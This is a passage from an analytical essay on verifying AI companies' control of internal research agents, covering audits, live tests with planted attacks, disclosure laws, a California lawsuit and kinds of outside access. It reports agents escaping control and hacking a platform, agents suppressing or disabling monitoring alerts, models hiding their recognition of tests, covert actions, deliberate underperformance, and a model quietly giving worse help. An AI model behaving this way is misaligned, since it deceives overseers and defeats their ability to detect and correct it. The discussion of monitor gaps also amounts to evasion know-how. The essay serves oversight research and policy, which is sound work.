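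Suppose a company says that it monitors all its internal research agents and that staff promptly review serious alerts. A written summary, a compliance audit and a live test would give different evidence for that statement. The numbers below are invented.

The summary records that the company made the claim to a regulator on a particular date. The regulator can compare the claim with the next summary, and an investigator can hold the company to it after an incident. But the person who wrote the summary may not know about an environment where the monitors are off. Readers could not tell from OpenAI's coverage figure, for example, that there was a gap in its monitoring of cybersecurity tests.

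An auditor would go further and look at records. Suppose the company lists 40 environments in which agents run, and the auditor picks ten at random. The monitors are on in all ten, and staff closed every alert within the two days that the company's framework allows. But if four of the 40 environments had a faulty monitor, a random sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time. The auditor would also miss an unlisted 41st environment, and would accept the two-day deadline even if an agent could do serious damage in ten minutes.

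In a live test, an assessor asks engineers where agents really run, then plants 60 harmless imitations of attacks among the agents' ordinary work. Of these, 48 reach a monitor, the monitors flag 40, and staff stop 30 in time, or half of the total. In the earlier calculation, *c* is therefore 48/60, or 0.80, *d* is 40/48, or 0.83, and *r* is 30/40, or 0.75. The company learns that the largest loss came from coverage, because 12 imitations never reached a monitor, and a better monitor would not have helped with those.

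With 60 attempts in the live test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Even if staff had stopped all 60, a failure rate of up to 5% would remain plausible. The result also depends on how realistic the imitations were and where the assessor planted them, and it goes out of date as the company's systems change.

California's and New York's laws provide for the summary, and Illinois's provides for the audit. An Illinois auditor might also run a live test if a company's framework made a claim that only such a test could check. But companies decide how specific their frameworks are, so the prospect of a test gives them a reason to promise less. A law could remove this incentive by specifying the claim companies must make, for instance by requiring every large developer to report what share of planted attacks its staff stopped in time.

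### Disclosure proposals and safety cases

Charnock and colleagues say that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal deployments. Two companies could file summaries that both satisfy the law and have almost nothing in common. The paper therefore lists questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Several of the questions would help an outsider judge whether a company has its agents under control:

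- Which uses does the company prohibit, such as putting code into production without a person's approval or letting a model change its own weights?
- Roughly how many employees can use internal models, and do the most capable models have tighter limits?
- What share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internally deployed models?
- How does the company revise its rules after an incident?

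The questions about capabilities seem less useful for this purpose. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report scores on public tests of research and engineering skill at every major update, or every 90 days if that is sooner. They concede that the most capable models may already score near the maximum on these tests, in which case outsiders would learn little from a new score.

Companies already publish some of this information. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development and became four times as productive on average. They also cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding agent to monitor and debug a training run. These statements show that agents work close to the training of new models, but not what proportion of the agents' changes a human expert reviewed.

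Recent reports contain more numbers on safeguards but little about human review, and Anthropic's August report redacts caveats about its weight controls. A shared list of questions would make companies easier to compare, provided it also specified the units. One of the paper's questions, "What safety mitigations are in place?", invites the vague answers that companies can already give.

More disclosure could also do harm. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving the exact ones only to regulators and trusted third parties. The public would then rely partly on officials who have no mechanism under current American laws for checking what they receive.

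OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This timing improves on rules that begin at release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from research and testing. The proposal would also require a company to stop training if it can't make a safety case, whereas SB 53 lets a company continue working after it submits its summary.

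Writing such a case for a training run would force a company to collect evidence that it may not have. To argue that agents in the run can't reach the internet, the company would need a recent test of the actual sandbox, and to argue that staff would stop a dangerous run, it would need to know how long stopping one takes. However, a company that judges its own case could repeat OpenAI's mistake in early July of resuming its tests too soon. An outside reviewer who received only the document would be in much the same position as the regulator who receives a summary. The reviewer would have to test the systems it describes to find an unlisted environment or an open connection.

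### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

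Bonta relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. These laws apply whether or not OpenAI had released a model, so the suit avoids the question of when duties towards internal models begin. But the state has to argue after the event that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and there is little agreement on what counts as adequate monitoring.

The complaint also shows how little a state may learn even when it can legally demand information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The office says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external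 communications. If that is accurate, the state received far less than the METR and Redwood investigators, whom OpenAI had invited to study its agents' transcripts. OpenAI had reason to be more guarded with an office that could sue it.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says the 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count of loss-of-control incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

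The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), this would probably mean monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

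Someone would still have to check that OpenAI had obeyed such an order. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI itself reported in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An order that only required OpenAI to install monitoring wouldn't fix that weakness. The court could appoint an independent monitor with the right to test the systems, which would give an outsider the enforceable access that the AI laws don't provide.

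The suit could also bring out more records. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. But if the company settles before trial, the public may see very few of them.

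## Whether model access, training access or company commitment is scarcer

A court order that let outsiders test OpenAI's live systems would help AI control most if the lack of such access is what limits their work. Researchers have named several other shortages, including access to the newest models, access to training, companies' willingness to act, and qualified people. Comparing these shortages means asking how much fixing each one alone would help.

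| The only change | What it would make possible | What would still be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get the newest models when staff do | Control experiments on the models that companies use internally | Finding out what those models can reach inside the company |
| Outsiders get training access | Tracing how a bad tendency arose | Learning whether a monitor sees the finished model's work |
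| Outsiders get white-box access | Detecting that a model has recognised a test without writing so | Learning whether anyone answers an alert |
| Outsiders get infrastructure access | Measuring coverage, detection and response | Explaining why a model misbehaves, or making the company fix anything |
| Companies accept slower work | Fuller monitoring and narrower permissions | Outside confirmation of either |
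| Companies hire more reviewers | Faster answers to alerts | Catching actions that never raise an alert |
| The field gains more assessors | Closer study of whatever companies already share | Entry to systems that companies keep closed |

Every row leaves something important undone, so it is more useful to ask which work each shortage is holding up now.

### The newest models

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for "model access parity", meaning that safety researchers and auditors outside AI companies should have models about as good as the ones employees use. It guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

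The essay is mainly about AI as labour. It predicts that outside groups will have billions of dollars to spend on AI work, which will be worth much less if their models are out of date. A fixed lag also puts them further behind as progress accelerates. The essay cites a forecast in which the best internal model of June 2028 speeds up software research 2.8 times, and a model three months older about twice. Outsiders with the older model would then work at roughly 70% of the insiders' pace. By February 2029, the forecast speedups are 84 times and 9 times, and the outsiders' pace falls to 11% of the insiders'. These figures depend on a forecast of very rapid acceleration, and according to the essay they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders mostly do work in which AI helps less than it does in software.

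It ranks five possible causes of a gap, from most to least severe: companies don't release a model at all, they release it late, they add safeguards, they charge too much or limit use, or they don't offer fine-tuning. In late June, the public could not get the most powerful internal models at any price, and according to the essay, it was plausible that companies would never again widely release a new generation. OpenAI has since released Astra, so wide releases have not ended yet.

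The essay predicted that safeguards would matter little, since its author had not seen safety researchers complain about them. Researchers did complain in the comments, where one wrote that safeguards against hacking had recently been "a huge issue for our control work". A filter can't easily distinguish a request for simulated sabotage from a request for real sabotage.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 caused a wider dispute. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the system card, which describes a new model's tests and safeguards, that the model would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and give less effective help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company soon apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but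 it did not remove them.

The stated target was fairly narrow, with examples such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* counters that the line between developing frontier models and researching their safety is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's filters have often blocked harmless requests.

A hidden limit is worse for control research than an open refusal. A team might test the model as a monitor and publish that it catches 60% of attacks, when it would have caught 80% without the limit. If the model had refused openly, the team would have known to discard the run. One commenter stopped using Fable for some research for fear that it was quietly doing worse work.

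Companies can exempt trusted researchers from a model's usual restrictions. According to the comments, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it an unrestricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for testing before release, while Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without its limits on AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both run application programmes for security researchers, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for research on AI itself. An exempted account is a target for thieves, so the company has to trust the researcher's security, but granting an exemption is still a much smaller concession than opening its live systems.

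Equal model access would help outsiders design and test control protocols, because a protocol that contains one model may not contain another released a few months later. Lack of model access may well be the more pressing shortage for people who design protocols, though equal access would do little to verify a company's claims about its own agents.

### Training access

Researchers complained about a lack of training access well before agents did much of the work inside AI companies. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) drew on published research and interviews with AI researchers. Some had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because they knew too little about how the company had trained the model. Many tests of a model's abilities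 at the time required only prompting, though it was better to fine-tune the model first.

Suppose a finished model disables a safety check in 5% of tests. An outsider with inference access can measure that rate, and training access could help explain it. By testing saved versions of the model, the outsider might find that the rate was near zero until the model trained on a certain batch of coding tasks. The training records might then reveal that those tasks rewarded any solution that ran quickly. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to repeat the training without those tasks and see whether the behaviour disappears.

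Outsiders can run a small version of that experiment on a model whose weights anyone can download, so they can study how misalignment arises in general without a company's help. But Bucknall and Trager point out that some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, and researchers can't use a small model to learn what happened in a particular company's training run.

Training access also helps evaluators check whether a test has shown everything a model can do. Charnock and colleagues, in their classification of model access, explain that a public product's guardrails can hide the model's true abilities, and that usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can train it to perform at its best, which red teams usually want to do in control evaluations.

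The best argument for putting training access first is that training shapes a model's tendencies. If outsiders could establish from the training records that a model would never attempt harm, its permissions and monitors would matter much less, but nobody can do this yet. Even with a complete account of how a bad tendency arose, an assessor wouldn't know whether a monitor covers the work the model is doing today.

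In practice, deep training access includes much infrastructure access, because agents use real tools while they train. Mother Jones quotes METR's view from October 2026 that people running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code and simulation tools. Training access and infrastructure access differ most once a company puts the finished model to everyday use.

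### White-box access and models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this ability, called evaluation awareness, as its main reason for letting outside evaluators study a model's internals.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test, without the removal, would have found only a little over half as many covert actions.

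Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, whereas its internal states showed signs of recognition 6.5% of the time. Using another technique, which translates internal states into text, Anthropic found unwritten signs of recognition 16% of the time. Researchers can't make these measurements from a model's answers alone.

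Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators receive the same kinds of access a company's own evaluators used, including to versions of the model in which the company has suppressed the internal signals that the model recognizes a test. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from the change, but some of the evidence comes from AI companies. In an open statement quoted by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

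This problem is most serious for tests of whether a model misbehaves without being told to. In a control evaluation, the red team tells the model to attack, so it matters less whether the model knows the situation is artificial. The model could still attack badly on purpose, and white-box access or fine-tuning can help expose that.

Evaluation awareness also strengthens the argument for infrastructure access. If nobody can be sure how a model will behave outside a test, a company has to rely more on safeguards that work whether or not the model treats a situation as a test, such as narrow permissions. An assessor has to look at the company's settings to check those safeguards.

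Apollo Research doesn't treat white-box access as sufficient either. It wrote in September that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo's own project at OpenAI needs more than models and training records, because to establish whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo has to check logs and know what wasn't logged.

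### The case that commitment matters most

A company's own staff already have the access that outsiders lack, but they have not always used it well. Outsiders' lack of access does not explain two of their failures. People at OpenAI saw an alert about the hacking tests in June and let the tests continue, and by August, Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its own human review.

A company that admits no outsiders but is willing to work more slowly can extend its monitors to every environment, narrow its agents' permissions, give reviewers time to read, and stop a suspicious run at once. Its agents are probably under better control than those of a company that gives assessors everything they ask for and ignores their reports, although nobody outside can confirm this. On this view, outside access only lets people see how committed a company is, and a company can be very committed without granting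 it.

Company commitment is scarce partly because it slows work down. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 400 actions, automatic checks and eight human approvals lengthened a two-hour job to more than three and a half hours. A company that accepts this delay could lose its lead to competitors that don't. Its safety staff will be under pressure to give approval early, and they have less power than the people who want the work finished.

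A company's commitment to safety may depend partly on what outsiders can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a market in which careful developers spend more on safety, while careless ones spend less and make similar claims. If independent auditors could show which claims were true, customers, insurers and investors could favour the careful developers.

Verification alone can persuade a company to adopt thorough control only if customers will pay more for it than it costs. Suppose control costs a company $50 million a year, and its customers would pay $80 million more for its products if they knew its agents were under control. Customers have no reason to believe an unverified claim, so the company would spend the $50 million and gain nothing. Verification would let it collect the extra $80 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If customers would pay only $20 million more, the company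 would lose money even with verification.

The second case may fit internal agents better. Customers care about outages and leaks of their data, but much of the harm from a rogue deployment would fall on people who buy nothing from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that markets have limits here, and that some developers don't focus on selling to businesses or on releasing products at all. Insurance, government purchasing rules or legal duties would have to supply the rest of the incentive.

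Verification also helps a company that is already committed. The paper points out that close-knit teams can stop noticing their own doubts, and that British and American government testers have found problems before release that developers then fixed. METR's discovery of a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring fits this pattern, since Anthropic invited the test but had not found the flaw itself.

The weakness of the reply is that outsiders can't verify anything without some commitment from the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Until then, the least committed companies can admit the fewest assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a partial remedy from financial auditing, in which the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a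 good reason. Refusal would then hurt the company only if the public learned of it.

If the aim is to prevent harm this year, company commitment seems scarcer than outside access, since only the company can change its own systems. Access may still be a better goal for outsiders, who can't supply commitment directly but can ask for access, publish what they find, and press for laws that penalize companies for poor results.

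### Reviewers and assessors

Reviewers are the people inside a company who read flagged actions. If 2,000 flags a day remain after filtering and each takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs about 63 reviewers working eight hours each. If it has only 20, they can read 640 flags, or 32%. Unless they can tell in advance which flags matter most, they will miss about two-thirds of the real alarms, and better monitors or outside research on detection won't change that.

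Outsiders could hardly fill this gap, because flags contain confidential code and research plans. To review them, a contractor would need more access to live systems than most assessors have. The company can hire and train reviewers itself, so a long queue of flags usually reflects its priorities. But the researchers best able to judge whether a change to training code is suspicious are the ones whose time the company most wants for other work. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluations also take up company staff time, because someone has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions.

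Assessors are scarce, with only a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide, according to an estimate reported by NPR. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise have usually come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

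In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with what employees produce. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic itself likened embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. Krell replies that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. His firm sells security services, but the comparison is reasonable.

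Money is less of an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* very tentatively estimates that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. AI companies can afford either. The paper also suggests training academics as auditors, because many already have the technical skills.

More staff would not have helped evaluators much when companies gave them too little time. SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days and got four, but according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With far more staff, SecureBio could have run more tests at once, but it still wouldn't have had weeks to follow up on what the first tests found.

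Equal model access could ease the shortage of assessors, since a small team with the best models can read far more than it could alone. The essay on parity suggests that such access might be worth more than making outside organisations ten times larger. The Hugging Face investigation gives some reason for doubt, as Ryan Greenblatt said afterwards that good approaches are lacking for understanding what many AI agents are doing together. Better models may reduce errors, but someone would still have to judge whether the results are right.

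For now, the terms of access seem to limit outside assessment more than the number of assessors does, but that could reverse quickly. If every company that signed the White House accord gave a team of six assessors the same terms of access that Anthropic gave METR, the field would need 36 people with rare skills and few ties to the industry.

### Tests that an auditor writes and the company builds

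Some substitutes for infrastructure access would need fewer visits. Under one 2026 proposal, an outside auditor would write a control test and the company would build it in its own systems. The auditor would send instructions describing the scoring and the workspace and permissions of the agent being tested, along with as much of the software as the auditor can write in advance. The auditor would also send a checklist for confirming that the company built the test correctly. A coding agent inside the company would fill in the rest with real code, accounts and monitors, and the company would then run the test on its internal models.

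The company reveals nothing about its systems and can read the whole test before running it. The auditor can send one test to several companies and ask them to repeat it after every major change, which a visiting team of two couldn't do. According to the proposal, coding agents in May 2026 probably couldn't build such tests without an engineer's help, but were expected to get better at this by the end of the year.

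A test run in a company's own deployment system would use its actual permissions and monitors, so it could expose a gap that engineers would leave out of a replica because they didn't know about it. If the company didn't warn its reviewers, the test would also measure their response. A model would probably find fewer signs of a test in the company's real code than in code an auditor invented.

The auditor still has to trust the company in several ways. The company chooses where to build the test, and may pick a team whose agents it monitors unusually well. The coding agent that builds the test may be a copy of the model under test, and could make the test too easy or leave signs that the tested copy would recognise. The auditor also sees only the results the company decides to share.

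Even an honest company could produce a misleading result by running the test more than once. Suppose its staff stop half of harmful actions on average, and each run of the test contains ten. The chance of stopping seven or more in a single run is about 17%. If engineers run the test five times, perhaps because they keep finding faults in the set-up, the chance that at least one run looks that good is 61%. They may sincerely believe the best run was the first one to work properly.

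*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing an auditor's tests. A company-built test lacks this protection. On the paper's four-level scale, such a test would provide about as much assurance as the lowest level, where auditors largely take the company's word, even though it reaches systems that audits at that level usually don't.

Several rules would reduce the need for trust. The auditor could choose the team at random from a list of all the environments where agents run, and have a different company's model build the test. The two sides could announce the number of runs beforehand, and the company could agree to report every run, including failed ones. The company could also promise not to train its models on the test, and the auditor could include distinctive text in the test that would later show whether it had. These rules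 would not reveal an environment missing from the list.

Another compromise is a secure enclave, protected hardware in which an auditor can test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production use. Unlike a test the company builds itself, a test run in an enclave stays hidden from the company. However, the enclave contains the model without the company's accounts, alerts or reviewers, so it substitutes better for white-box access than for infrastructure access.

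The company-built test would be most credible if combined with a short inspection. An assessor could visit once to compare the finished test with the specification, watch the first run, and look for environments the company had left off its list. The company could then repeat the test alone for a few months, until its systems had changed enough to need another visit.
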